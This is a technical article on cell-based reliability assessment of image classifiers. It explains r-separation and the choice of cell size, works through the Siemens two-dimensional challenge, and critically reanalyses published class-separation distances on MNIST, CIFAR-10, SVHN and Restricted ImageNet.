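# The r-separation assumption and the choice of cell radius in robustness-based reliability models

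## What a cell-based reliability estimate needs from its cells

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks, which engineers fit to large collections of labelled pictures. The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale picture and three for each pixel of a colour one. Engineers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so a picture made of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, which is the classifier's input space.

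Engineers usually grade a classifier by counting its errors on labelled images that it did not see in training. This count is limited as evidence of safety because the test images may not come in the same proportions as images in service. A network that labels an image correctly can also fail on an adversarial example, a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model that accounts for both problems in one estimate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to robots and to more practical treatment of images. The model divides the input space into small regions, called cells, and adds up the results of testing the classifier in each.

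### The probability of misclassification per input

How often a classifier fails depends on the inputs it receives. Software engineers describe a system's inputs with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it will receive in use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". For a telephone service, the profile can be a short table of operations and their probabilities. In slides on a call-forwarding product, Musa (1999) gave a probability of 0.18 to a voice call that a subscriber without a pager answers. Images do not fall into a short list of operations, so the profile for an image classifier is a probability density $Op(x)$ over the whole input space.

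The probability of misclassification per input, or pmi, is the chance that the classifier gives the wrong label to the next input from that profile. Zhao and colleagues write it as

$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the input space and $I(x)$ equals 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 if it does not. Anyone who drew independent pictures from the profile for ever would find that a share $\lambda$ of them came back with the wrong label. The measure adapts an older one, the probability of failure on demand, which engineers use for equipment such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system. It also has close relatives in current work: *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses a "probability of failure per classification", the sum of the probabilities of a false positive and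 a false negative.

Because the integral includes the profile, the same classifier can have a good pmi in one job and a poor one in another. The effect also occurs in language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If four questions in five resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the same model's expected score is about 84%. If the proportions are reversed, it is about 62%.

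### The sum over cells

Nobody can evaluate the integral point by point, so Zhao and colleagues partition the input space into $m$ cells that cover it without overlapping. Each cell $i$ gets two numbers. One is $Op_i$, the probability that an input in use falls in the cell. The other is the cell's unastuteness $\lambda_i$, the probability that the classifier mislabels an input drawn from that cell. The pmi is then

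$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\, \lambda_i .$$

Up to this point the formula involves no approximation; it only sorts the errors by where they occur. Suppose an input space has three cells:

| Cell | Probability in use | Unastuteness | Contribution to pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The classifier mislabels about 13 inputs in a thousand, and three quarters of those errors come from cell C, which receives only one input in twenty. A plain average of the three unastuteness values would give 0.070, more than five times the correct figure, because it gives the rare cell the same weight as the others. If the machine moved to a site where the probabilities of A and C were swapped, the pmi would rise to 0.143.

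In practice both columns are estimates. For $Op_i$, Zhao and colleagues fit a smooth density to existing images, which works if those images represent actual use. They acknowledge that training sets are often unrepresentative, because their builders tend to balance the classes on purpose.

$\lambda_i$ can be assessed by formal proof or by random sampling. A formal proof determines whether the classifier gives a wrong answer anywhere in the cell. Random sampling estimates $\lambda_i$ as the share of inputs drawn from the cell that the classifier gets wrong. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) connects the question of whether any wrong answer exists to security, where an attacker looks for a single bad input. It connects the share of wrong answers to safety in ordinary use, where a risk below some threshold is acceptable.

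The sum uses the proportion of each cell that the model misclassifies, which sampling can estimate directly. Proofs can also help. Existing tools usually prove correctness for only part of a cell, but a cautious assessor can count the rest as error. (Dong and colleagues set the unastuteness to the proportion of the cell that the proof covers, which looks like a mistake, since that part contains no errors.) Sampling also requires a rule for drawing inputs. Zhao and colleagues sample uniformly from the whole cell, arguing that images so close together differ only by noise. Real variation is often less simple, since a change of lighting shifts many pixels at once. Dong and colleagues accept that uniform sampling needs to be justified in each application.

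### Why one correct label per cell

Much of the testing literature concerns robustness. A classifier is robust around a picture if it gives every point within some distance the same label it gives the picture, whether or not that label is correct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input, which is perfectly robust but useless.

A reliability estimate needs astuteness, which means that the classifier gives the correct label throughout a region. Zhao and colleagues take the term from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), and that paper drew the notion from earlier work. There, a classifier is astute at a picture with radius $\varepsilon$ only if it labels every point within $\varepsilon$ of the picture correctly. Zhao and colleagues use a proportion instead, so a cell in which the classifier gets 99.9%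 of inputs right has an unastuteness of 0.001.

Measuring astuteness by sampling requires the correct label of every sampled point, and labeling thousands of near-identical pictures by hand for each cell is impractical. The model instead gives every sampled point the label of a known example in the same cell, which is sound only if the whole cell has one correct label.

The three-cell example shows what goes wrong when a cell contains more than one class. Suppose that half of the inputs arriving in cell C are dogs and half are cats, and that the tester's only labelled picture from the cell is a dog. If a classifier separates the two animals perfectly, the tester marks all its "cat" answers as errors and records an unastuteness of 0.5, which adds 0.025 to the pmi. The estimate is then 0.0282, when the true value is 0.0032. A second classifier is identical elsewhere but answers "dog" to everything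 in cell C. The tester records an unastuteness of 0 there, so the estimate is 0.0032 when the true value is 0.0282. The estimate therefore ranks the worse classifier far ahead of the better one, and extra sampling would not correct this. Zhao and colleagues set a cell's unastuteness to 1 when examples of two classes have appeared in it, but this does not help with a mixed cell in which only one class has appeared so far.

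### r-separation

A claim about distance justifies assuming one label per cell. The distance is usually L-infinity, the largest difference between two images at any single pixel value. Two images that differ by 0.1 at every pixel are 0.1 apart, and two that differ by 0.9 at one pixel and agree everywhere else are 0.9 apart.

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The separation distance is thus $2r$, and the separation radius is $r$. They introduced the idea to study the conflict between robustness and accuracy, not to estimate reliability. Training methods that make networks robust tend to lower their accuracy, and some researchers had concluded that this was unavoidable. Yang and colleagues proved that it is avoidable for r-separated data, because some classifier is astute with radius $r$ at every example.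 The classifier in their proof assigns each point to the nearest class. A point within $r$ of a dog is at least $2r - r = r$ from every cat, so "cat" can never be strictly nearer. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier, and the networks they trained fell well short of it.

Zhao and colleagues apply r-separation to reliability assessment, but they also need a stronger assumption. r-separation concerns images that belong to some class, whereas a cell contains many points that may belong to none, such as a picture of a dog with random noise on every pixel. To label these points too, they assume what they call an r-stable ground truth, meaning that the correct label does not change within a cell whose radius is below $r$. They also assume that existing data suffice to estimate $r$. Yang and colleagues are more careful about this. They measured distances in four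 image datasets and state that their findings describe the data, not the underlying distribution. Dogs that look very like cats may exist but be too rare to appear in the datasets.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) calls full separability a "very strong" assumption and instead bases the radius on how separable a given distribution is. Even when every input has a definite label, a radius slightly larger than this analysis supports can considerably change the best robust classifier. A cell-based estimate could therefore go wrong because the chosen $r$ is too large, as well as because no separating $r$ exists.

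### Three rules for the size of a cell

The side length $s$ of a cubic cell is its full width along one axis, and its radius $\varepsilon$ is the distance from its centre to a face, so $s = 2\varepsilon$. In L-infinity distance, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is a cube of side $2\varepsilon$. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues use "radius" for the full side length in their two-dimensional example.

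A square sheet of paper, one unit wide, has red and blue dots on it. No red dot is closer than 0.2 to a blue one, so $2r = 0.2$ and $r = 0.1$. One red dot lies 0.3 from the left edge, and a blue dot lies at the same height, 0.5 from that edge.

If a grid divides the sheet into squares, two points in the same square are at most one side length apart in $L_\infty$ distance. Squares of side 0.19 can therefore never hold both dots, but a square of side 0.25 can, for instance if it runs from 0.27 to 0.52. In general, two differently labelled examples cannot share a cube of side $s$ if $s < 2r$, or equivalently if the cell radius $\varepsilon = s/2$ is less than $r$.

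A square centred on the red dot can replace the grid. If it extends $\varepsilon = 0.15$ in each direction, it runs from 0.15 to 0.45 and misses the blue dot. It reaches the blue dot only when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. So a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an example contains no differently labelled example if $\varepsilon < 2r$.

This second rule can mislead an assessor who relies on it alone. The same square around the blue dot runs from 0.35 to 0.65, so the two squares overlap between 0.35 and 0.45. A point at 0.4 would have to be both red and blue, although neither square contains a dot of the wrong colour. With $\varepsilon = 0.09$, the red square stops at 0.39 and the blue one starts at 0.41, so the conflict disappears. The general condition for avoiding such conflicts is $\varepsilon < r$. If two balls of different colours shared a point, that point would lie within $\varepsilon$ of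 both centres, so the centres would be at most $2\varepsilon < 2r$ apart, which separation rules out.

An assessor who gives each ball the label of its centre therefore needs $\varepsilon < r$, the same limit as for a grid. This limit does not determine how far below $r$ the radius should be. In the 2025 overview, Zhao would derive the radius from the specification of the whole system and the means testers have to determine correct labels. Zhao considers how to translate system requirements into such settings an open research question.

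### Small cells and large cells

Filling a unit cube in $d$ dimensions takes $(1/s)^d$ cubes of side $s$, so smaller cells mean more checking. Larger cells require less checking, but each is more likely to contain two classes and so have no single correct label.

The number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. With $s = 0.1$ there are 10 cells in one dimension and 100 in two. Even a 10-by-10-pixel greyscale image has 100 dimensions and would need $10^{100}$ cells, and halving $s$ would multiply that number by $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$. Checking every cell is therefore feasible for toy problems but not for images.

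Zhao and colleagues suggest ranking the cells by their probability in use, checking from the top until the checked cells account for, say, 99% of the profile, and assuming the worst about the remainder. In the three-cell example, checking A and B covers 95%. Setting the unastuteness of C to 1 then gives a pmi of 0.0532, four times the true value but on the safe side. Dong and colleagues instead place balls around the collected pictures, pick $k$ of them at random, and take the average of their unastuteness weighted by probability in use,

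$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated $Op_i$. This is much cheaper and can err in the other direction. If the draw happened to pick only A and B, the result would be 0.0034 when the true pmi is 0.0132, and since Dong and colleagues compute the variance from the balls in the sample, the missing cell would not widen the error bar.

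## A two-dimensional example: the unit square divided into cells

Zhao and colleagues explain their model using pairs of numbers as inputs instead of images, so the input space is a square and a computer can check every cell in it. Simple arithmetic is also enough to show that smaller cells increase the number to check, while larger cells are more likely to contain inputs from different classes.

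### The Siemens challenge

The problem comes from the *AI Dependability Assessment Student's Challenge*, which the transport division of the German company Siemens published in 2021. Student teams had to classify points and then argue how rarely their classifier would go wrong. The company deliberately reduced safety decisions, such as telling a red signal light from a green one, to a problem with two input numbers. It reasoned that if nobody could solve this version, nobody should expect to solve the harder ones.

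Siemens describes the task as a game. An assessor chooses a region $S$ of the unit square (all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1) and a probability distribution $P$ over the square. The assessor draws points from $P$ and labels each one red if it lies in $S$ and green otherwise. A safety expert receives the labelled points but knows neither $S$ nor $P$. She trains a classifier and has to give an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next point from $P$.

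That probability is the pmi, and $P$ is the operational profile. Siemens suggests that a bound of $10^{-3}$ or lower could be enough for safety-related uses, while safety-critical uses would need a much lower bound. Labelling a red point green could cause an accident, whereas the opposite mistake only costs money. Zhao and colleagues count both mistakes equally, though they note that their model can handle them separately.

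Siemens also lets entrants assume that the labels are correct and that the classes do not overlap, so no point is both red and green. The second assumption is weaker than r-separation, because two regions can touch without overlapping.

### From the smallest distance to the grid

Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest L-infinity distance between a red point and a green point was 0.004013. They then divided the square into a 250 by 250 grid of 62,500 cells, each with a side length of 0.004 and an area of 0.000016.

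For example, the point (0.5031, 0.2178) falls in the cell that runs from 0.500 to 0.504 across and from 0.216 to 0.220 up. Any other point in that cell is at most 0.004 away, so it cannot be a known point of the other colour. The cell width is only 0.000013 less than the smallest distance between known points of different colours. With 249 columns, each cell would be 0.004016 wide, which is too wide, so Zhao and colleagues used the coarsest grid of equal squares that the data allowed. One new green point within 0.004 of a red one could put both colours in the same cell.

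Zhao and colleagues call the side length of 0.004 a "radius", $\varepsilon$. They also write $\hat r = 0.004013$ for the full distance between the closest pair, which is $2r$ under their own definition of r-separation.

| Quantity | Value | Published symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between a red and a green point ($2r$) | 0.004013 | $\hat r$ |
| Separation radius ($r$) | 0.0020065 | none |
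| Side length of a cell ($s$) | 0.004 | $\varepsilon$ |
| Cell radius | 0.002 | none |

The two departures cancel because comparing two full widths gives the same result as comparing two half widths. A footnote in both versions of the paper states that the "radius" is the side length of the square cell. The workshop slides *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES* (Zhao, 2021) also give the rule as a comparison of the "cell size" with the "r-separation".

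A reader who missed the footnote and took 0.004 as a true radius would make the cells 0.008 wide, twice the permitted width. The grid would have 15,625 cells and take a quarter as much work to check. It would seem to pass the test, because 0.004 is less than 0.004013, but the closest red and green points could share a cell. Centring the squares on the data would not fix this, since the squares around the closest pair would overlap by nearly half their width.

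To assign each cell a probability, Zhao and colleagues first estimate the profile by kernel density estimation, which places a bell-shaped hill over each data point and adds up the hills. They then multiply the height of the resulting surface at each cell's centre by the cell's area. They chose a hill width of 0.2 by cross-validation. This is the width of fifty cells, so neighbouring cells receive almost identical probabilities.

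### How a cell gets its label

Zhao and colleagues sort the cells into three types, depending on which labelled points each contains, and handle the correct label differently for each type.

A normal cell contains at least one labelled point, and all its labelled points agree. The whole cell takes their label.

A cross-boundary cell contains labelled points of both colours. It gets no label, and its unastuteness is 1, as mentioned above. The grid has no such cells at the start, because the side length is smaller than the smallest distance in the data. Adding new labelled points can create them, but Dong and colleagues expect them to be very rare if the estimate of $r$ is accurate.

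Most cells in a fine grid are empty, meaning they contain no labelled point. A dataset of 10,000 points could occupy at most 16% of the 62,500 cells. For an empty cell, the tester runs the classifier on random points from the cell, takes its most common answer as the correct label, and then measures the same classifier against that label.

This works if the classifier is right in more than half of the cell. Suppose that three empty cells are entirely red:

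| Share of the cell that the classifier labels red | Label by majority vote | Recorded unastuteness | True unastuteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | red | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30% | green | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0% | green | 0 | 1 |

Under the vote, a cell in which the classifier is always wrong gets a perfect score, and with two classes the measured unastuteness can never exceed 0.5. Zhao and colleagues exclude the bad cases by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. They call this assumption strong where the input space has "failure regions", in which the classifier does worse than chance, and suggest either finding those regions by some new method or paying people to label points in them.

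### Results on three datasets

Zhao and colleagues ran the same procedure on two more synthetic sets of points in the square, one with sparse training data and one with dense. The last row of the table is the published time per cell multiplied by the number of cells.

| | Siemens example | Sparse set | Dense set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between classes | 0.004013 | 0.004392 | 0.002001 |
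| Side length | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Cells | 62,500 | 62,500 | 250,000 |
| Training error | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |
| Test error | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Average unastuteness | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Estimated pmi | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Time per cell (seconds) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Total time | 42 minutes | 31 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |

The average unastuteness weights every cell equally, so it would equal the pmi if inputs fell evenly over the square. In the Siemens example, the pmi is 1.6 times the average. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boundary between the colours runs near the middle of the square, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes and the profile is also densest. In the sparse set, the profile is nearly flat and the two figures differ by only 3%.

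Zhao and colleagues call $r$ a "difficulty indicator", meaning that classification is harder when $r$ is smaller. The order is reversed across these three datasets. The dense set has the smallest distance and the lowest test error, and the sparse set has the largest distance and the highest test error. Three datasets are weak evidence, but one would expect this pattern if the measured distance depended mainly on how tightly the points were packed.

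The estimated pmi is also well below the test error in all three cases, by a factor of 3.7 in the Siemens example and almost ten in the sparse set. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers are robust, and they describe their estimate as a middle point between the average unastuteness and the test error. That reading is hard to reconcile with the definition of pmi. If the test points come from the operational profile, the share that the classifier mislabels is already a direct estimate of the pmi, as Zhao and colleagues point out when they discuss ordinary accuracy testing. The cell-based figure is therefore too low, unless the test points were few or came from a different distribution.

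The vote in empty cells could explain much of the gap. Suppose that inputs fall evenly over the square, the true boundary is a straight line of length 1, and the classifier's boundary lies slightly to one side of it. A test error of 0.0180 then corresponds to a strip 0.0180 wide, or four and a half cells, in which every answer is wrong. Most of the affected cells lie wholly inside the strip, and the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout each of them. If such a cell is empty, the vote returns that wrong answer and the cell's unastuteness is recorded as 0. In the sparse set, the strip would be 20 cells wide.

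Labelled points inside the strip would reveal the error, but there are probably few of them. The collected data in the Siemens example are the training set, and the network labels all but 0.05% of it correctly. Its mistakes must therefore lie mostly where there are no training points, and there the classifier's own labels count as correct. Denser data leave less room for such mistakes, and in the dense set the test error is only 1.5 times the pmi.

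The published error bar reflects none of this. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence for the Siemens example is 0.004899, only 0.000008 above the estimate. (The table's variance column seems to hold standard deviations, since the estimate plus 1.96 times the entry gives the printed bound.) The bound is this tight because the model treats the uncertainties in different cells as independent, so they largely cancel over 62,500 cells. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify. It is especially doubtful for the cell probabilities, because those of neighbouring cells are computed from the same hills. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a cell has the wrong label.

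### What smaller cells cost and what larger ones risk

At 0.04 seconds per cell, checking the whole square takes $0.04/s^2$ seconds. If each cell gets one label, smaller cells reduce the mislabeled area. Suppose the true boundary between red and green is a vertical line from the bottom of the square to the top. The line passes through one cell in every row, or $1/s$ cells out of $1/s^2$, so it crosses a fraction $s$ of them.

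| Side length | Cells | Time to check | Cells that the boundary crosses | Share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 4 seconds | 10 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 100 seconds | 50 | 2% |
| 0.004 | 62,500 | 42 minutes | 250 | 0.4% |
| 0.0004 | 6,250,000 | 69 hours | 2,500 | 0.04% |

Halving the side length halves the affected area and quadruples the time. A longer boundary crosses proportionally more cells, and a slanting one crosses up to 1.4 times as many for the same length. The time per cell would also rise with the amount of data, because Dong and colleagues compute each cell's probability by adding a contribution from every data point. Zhao and colleagues regard computing time as cheaper than human labelling. A hundred machines, each checking its own part of the grid, could cut the 69 hours to about 42 minutes.

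At the side length that Zhao and colleagues chose, the boundary crosses 250 cells, which cover 0.4% of the square. Any single label for one of these cells must be wrong for some of the points in it. If inputs fall evenly, 0.4% of them land in these cells, which is close to the failure rate that the method is meant to measure, an estimated pmi of 0.0049. Setting the unastuteness of the 250 cells to 1 would add 0.004 to the pmi, four times the bound of $10^{-3}$ that Siemens suggested.

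To bring that contribution down to $10^{-3}$, the assessor would need a side length of 0.001, which means a million cells and 11 hours of computing. A contribution of $10^{-4}$ would take 100 million cells and about 46 days on one machine. The separation rule is already satisfied at a side length of 0.004, because it depends only on the labelled points and not on how accurate the final estimate has to be.

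One advantage of large cells is that mixed cells are easier to notice. If 10,000 points fell evenly over the square, a cell of side 0.1 would hold about 100 of them. Any such cell that the boundary crossed near its middle would almost certainly contain both colours, and the tester would set its unastuteness to 1. The estimate would be far too high, perhaps 0.1, but it would err on the safe side. A cell of side 0.004 would hold 0.16 points on average. The boundary would cross cells covering a much smaller total area, but hardly any of them would contain points of both colours.

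### Which way an unnoticed boundary distorts the estimate

The cats and dogs example in the previous section showed that a mixed cell can make a good classifier look bad and a bad one look good. With two classes, this effect has an exact formula. Suppose a cell is labeled red because its only data point is red. Let $f$ be the share of the cell that is actually green, and let $a$ be the share of this green part that the classifier labels correctly.

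The tester marks every "green" answer as an error. The correct answers in the green part therefore add $af$ to the recorded unastuteness when they should add nothing. The classifier's mistakes in the green part, where it answers "red", make up $(1-a)f$ of the cell and should count as errors, but the tester marks them as correct. The recorded value differs from the true one by

$$af - (1-a)f = f(2a-1).$$

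The estimate is therefore too high if the classifier gets more than half of the green part right, and too low if it gets less than half right. With $f = 0.3$, the estimated unastuteness is 0.24 too high for a classifier that labels 90% of the green part correctly, and 0.18 too low for one that labels only 20% of it correctly. Underestimation is the dangerous error for a safety argument, and it occurs where the classifier is weakest.

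In the example with a straight boundary and cells with a side length of 0.004, the 250 cells that the boundary crosses could together change the pmi by anything from $-0.004$ to $+0.004$. The upper bound of 0.004899 allows for an error only about 1/500 as large as 0.004.

A perfect classifier would not score zero either. Suppose that the crossed cells are all empty. In each one, the classifier correctly answers "red" on one side of the line and "green" on the other. The tester labels the cell by vote, which gives it the color of the larger side, and counts the smaller side as errors. The recorded unastuteness is at most 0.5 and averages 0.25 over all the positions in which the line could cross the cells. The perfect classifier's estimated pmi would thus average 0.001, which equals the entire $10^{-3}$ bound.

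### Why separation needs a gap

All of this assumes that the boundary passes through the interior of some cells. In the Siemens example, r-separation cannot hold over the whole square, so we cannot use it to rule this out on the grounds that it keeps the classes a fixed distance apart.

If every point of the square is either red or green and both colours occur, a straight line inside the square joins any red point to any green point. No two points of the square are more than 1 apart in L-infinity distance, so if the line is divided into 250 equal steps, each step is at most 0.004 long. Because the line starts at a red point and ends at a green one, at least one step must have ends of different colours. Those ends are at most 0.004 apart, which contradicts a separation distance of 0.004013.

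The argument works for any number of steps, not just 250. With a million steps, the two points would be at most a millionth apart, and adding more steps makes this limit as small as we like, so no positive distance can separate the classes. In mathematical terms, the square is connected, which implies that it cannot be divided into two non-empty parts with a positive distance between them. The same proof works for more than two labels and in any number of dimensions, including the space of all possible images.

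In the Siemens game every point of the square has a colour, because the assessor labels a point red if it is in $S$ and green otherwise. The distance of 0.004013 is therefore a property of the assessor's sample. If $P$ gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the boundary, the smallest distance will shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

Each cell of a fixed grid could still have one correct label if the boundary ran exactly along the grid lines. Zhao and colleagues had no reason to expect that, because they placed the lines without knowing $S$.

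Separation could hold in a different sense if there were a gap between the classes, containing only points that have no true label or that $P$ never produces. The rules of the game exclude unlabelled points. They allow the assessor to choose a $P$ that avoids a strip along the boundary, but they do not require it.

The cells would cover such a gap like the rest of the square. The cells inside the strip would be empty, so the classifier would vote on their labels, and the tester would measure the classifier's performance on inputs that never occur. These cells would also carry weight in the final sum. If inputs were spread evenly outside a strip 0.004 wide, hills with a width of 0.2 would make the estimated density in the middle of the strip only about 1% lower than without a gap.

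Zhao and colleagues expect a stable label in real applications, where the inputs have "physical meanings", but they do not claim that every point of an input space lies safely inside one class. Dong and colleagues add that most empty cells "will remain empty forever", because once the cells are small enough, only a few contain a physically plausible image, and fewer still contain one that could turn up in a given application. They would redo the partition if the estimate of $r$ changed significantly as labelled data accumulated. A smaller $r$ would require more cells. The dense set, for example, has half the separation distance of the Siemens example and needs four times as many cells.

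The reply is reasonable for photographs, since an image made of random pixel values looks like static, but it does not help with the Siemens example, where any pair of numbers is as plausible as any other. The reply also fits poorly with the calculation. A cell that will never receive an input should have zero probability, but Dong and colleagues, for simplicity, do not distinguish such cells from those that new data will eventually fill. Both kinds take their probability from the smoothed density and count in the average unastuteness.

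Physically meaningful inputs can also change gradually from one class to another. A person can draw a series of shapes that leads from a clear 4 to a clear 9 in arbitrarily small steps. The two classes can then be a positive distance apart only if some of the shapes in between never occur in use or have no correct label. The pmi counts every answer as right or wrong, so an assessor who expected shapes without a correct label would have to decide separately how to score them.

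## Measured distances between classes in four image datasets

In the unit square, the gap between the classes existed only in the sample. For photographs, the main evidence of a gap comes from distances that Yang and colleagues measured in 2020 to settle an argument about training. Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both cite these measurements as their reason for believing in r-separation.

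### The dispute about accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training makes a network robust by finding, at every step, the small change to each training image that misleads the network most, and then training on the changed images. This can reduce accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Yang's group trained an ordinary network that labelled 93.8% of the test images correctly but none under attack. The most robust network in the comparison labelled 84.5% of the test images correctly, and 48.6% under attack.

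Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a loss may be inevitable, and proved that it is for one artificial kind of data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small.

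With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, one weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, making its sign wrong more than 99% of the time. The attacker can't flip the sign of the first feature, because its values are +1 and −1, but a classifier that relies on it alone is right only 95% of the time.

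Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with accuracy $1-\delta$ on this data has accuracy at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ under attack, where $p$ is the probability that the first feature matches the label. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built from the exact distribution.

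Yang's group accepted the theorem but denied that images resemble the data in it. The theorem's weak features follow bell curves, which have no end, so any combination of them can occur with either label. The first feature is also sometimes wrong, so the classes overlap. If the first feature were always right, two examples with different labels would differ by 2 in that feature, and the classes would be separated. The factor $p/(1-p)$ would then be infinite, and the theorem would rule nothing out. The dispute thus came to depend on whether the classes in real image collections overlap.

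### Searching for the closest pair

Yang and colleagues examined MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house-number digits. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet photographs into nine classes.

One search found the closest training image with a different label for every training image, in L-infinity distance. A second search did the same for every test image, again looking in the training set. Both searches were exact, since a faster approximate search could miss the closest image. The smallest distance that each search found over all images is the separation distance $2r$ of that data.

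| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 73,257 | 257,748 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 26,032 | 10,150 |
| Smallest distance, train to train ($2r$) | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Smallest distance, test to train | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |
| Separation radius $r$, from the training images | 0.369 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.090 |
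| Usual attack radius | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |

The attack radius is the largest change to each pixel value that researchers usually allow an attacker on that dataset. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicated or badly labelled images.

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a distance of 0.212 is 54 steps on that scale. Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels therefore differ by at least 54 steps in at least one pixel value, though their other pixel values may be much closer.

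Both distances are more than twice the attack radius on all four datasets, which was enough for the group's argument about training. A reliability assessor needs the distances themselves because they limit the side length of a cell. MNIST allows the widest cells, with a side length just under 0.737. Even so, a grid for MNIST needs two intervals for each of the 784 pixels, which gives $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$.

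### The "3 to 7 times" claim

The table of distances in the 2020 paper carries the caption that the separation of real data is 3 to 7 times the typical perturbation radius. Zhao and colleagues repeat the figure as a statement about $r$, which they describe as "normally" 3 to 7 times bigger than the radius in robustness studies, and Dong and colleagues repeat it in the same form. Dividing the training distances by the attack radii gives the following:

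| | Separation distance $2r$ ÷ attack radius | Separation radius $r$ ÷ attack radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 36 | 18 |

The caption is correct for the full distance $2r$ on the first three datasets. The reliability papers apply it to $r$ instead, which overstates the separation radius by a factor of two.

An assessor who took the sentence literally could choose cells that are too large. On SVHN, three times the attack radius is 0.093, but the measured $r$ is 0.047. Balls of radius 0.09 around the closest pair of differently labelled images would overlap by nearly half their width in the pixel value where the images differ most. On CIFAR-10, seven times the attack radius is 0.217, and a ball of that radius around one image of the closest pair would contain the other.

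The weaker claim, that $r$ is larger than the usual attack radius, holds for all four datasets. On SVHN, $r$ is only about 1.5 times the attack radius, which fits poorly with the group's statement that the attack radius is *much* smaller than $r$. The ratio also depends heavily on the attack radius. On Restricted ImageNet, the full distance is 36 times the attack radius because the group used a radius of 0.005. With the 0.031 it used for CIFAR-10, the ratio would be 5.8 for the full distance and 2.9 for $r$.

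The factor of two is easy to lose because papers use different conventions. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), a theoretical paper on how large a robust network has to be, defines its separation constant as half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) cites earlier measurements on real data and compares the perturbation radius with the whole distance. Either convention works if the ratio matches the quantity used.

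### The random-label control

A large distance between classes might only reflect how sparsely any collection of images fills its space. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label and measured again. These are the distances between training images:

| | Smallest, true labels | Smallest, random labels | Average, true labels | Average, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
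| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

The average is the mean, over all images, of the distance to the nearest image with a different label. The smallest distance falls sharply in every row when labels are assigned at random. With ten classes, random labels differ for nine pairs in ten, so most of the closest pairs, which share a class under the true labels, get different ones. The smallest distance in Restricted ImageNet falls to zero because the dataset contains duplicate photographs. The group concluded that images are much farther apart between classes than within them.

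The averages give much weaker support for this. On CIFAR-10 the average falls by 0.003, so the nearest image of a different class is about as far from a typical image as the nearest image with an arbitrary different label. The average changes noticeably only on MNIST. True labels thus matter for near copies but have little effect on the distances between most images.

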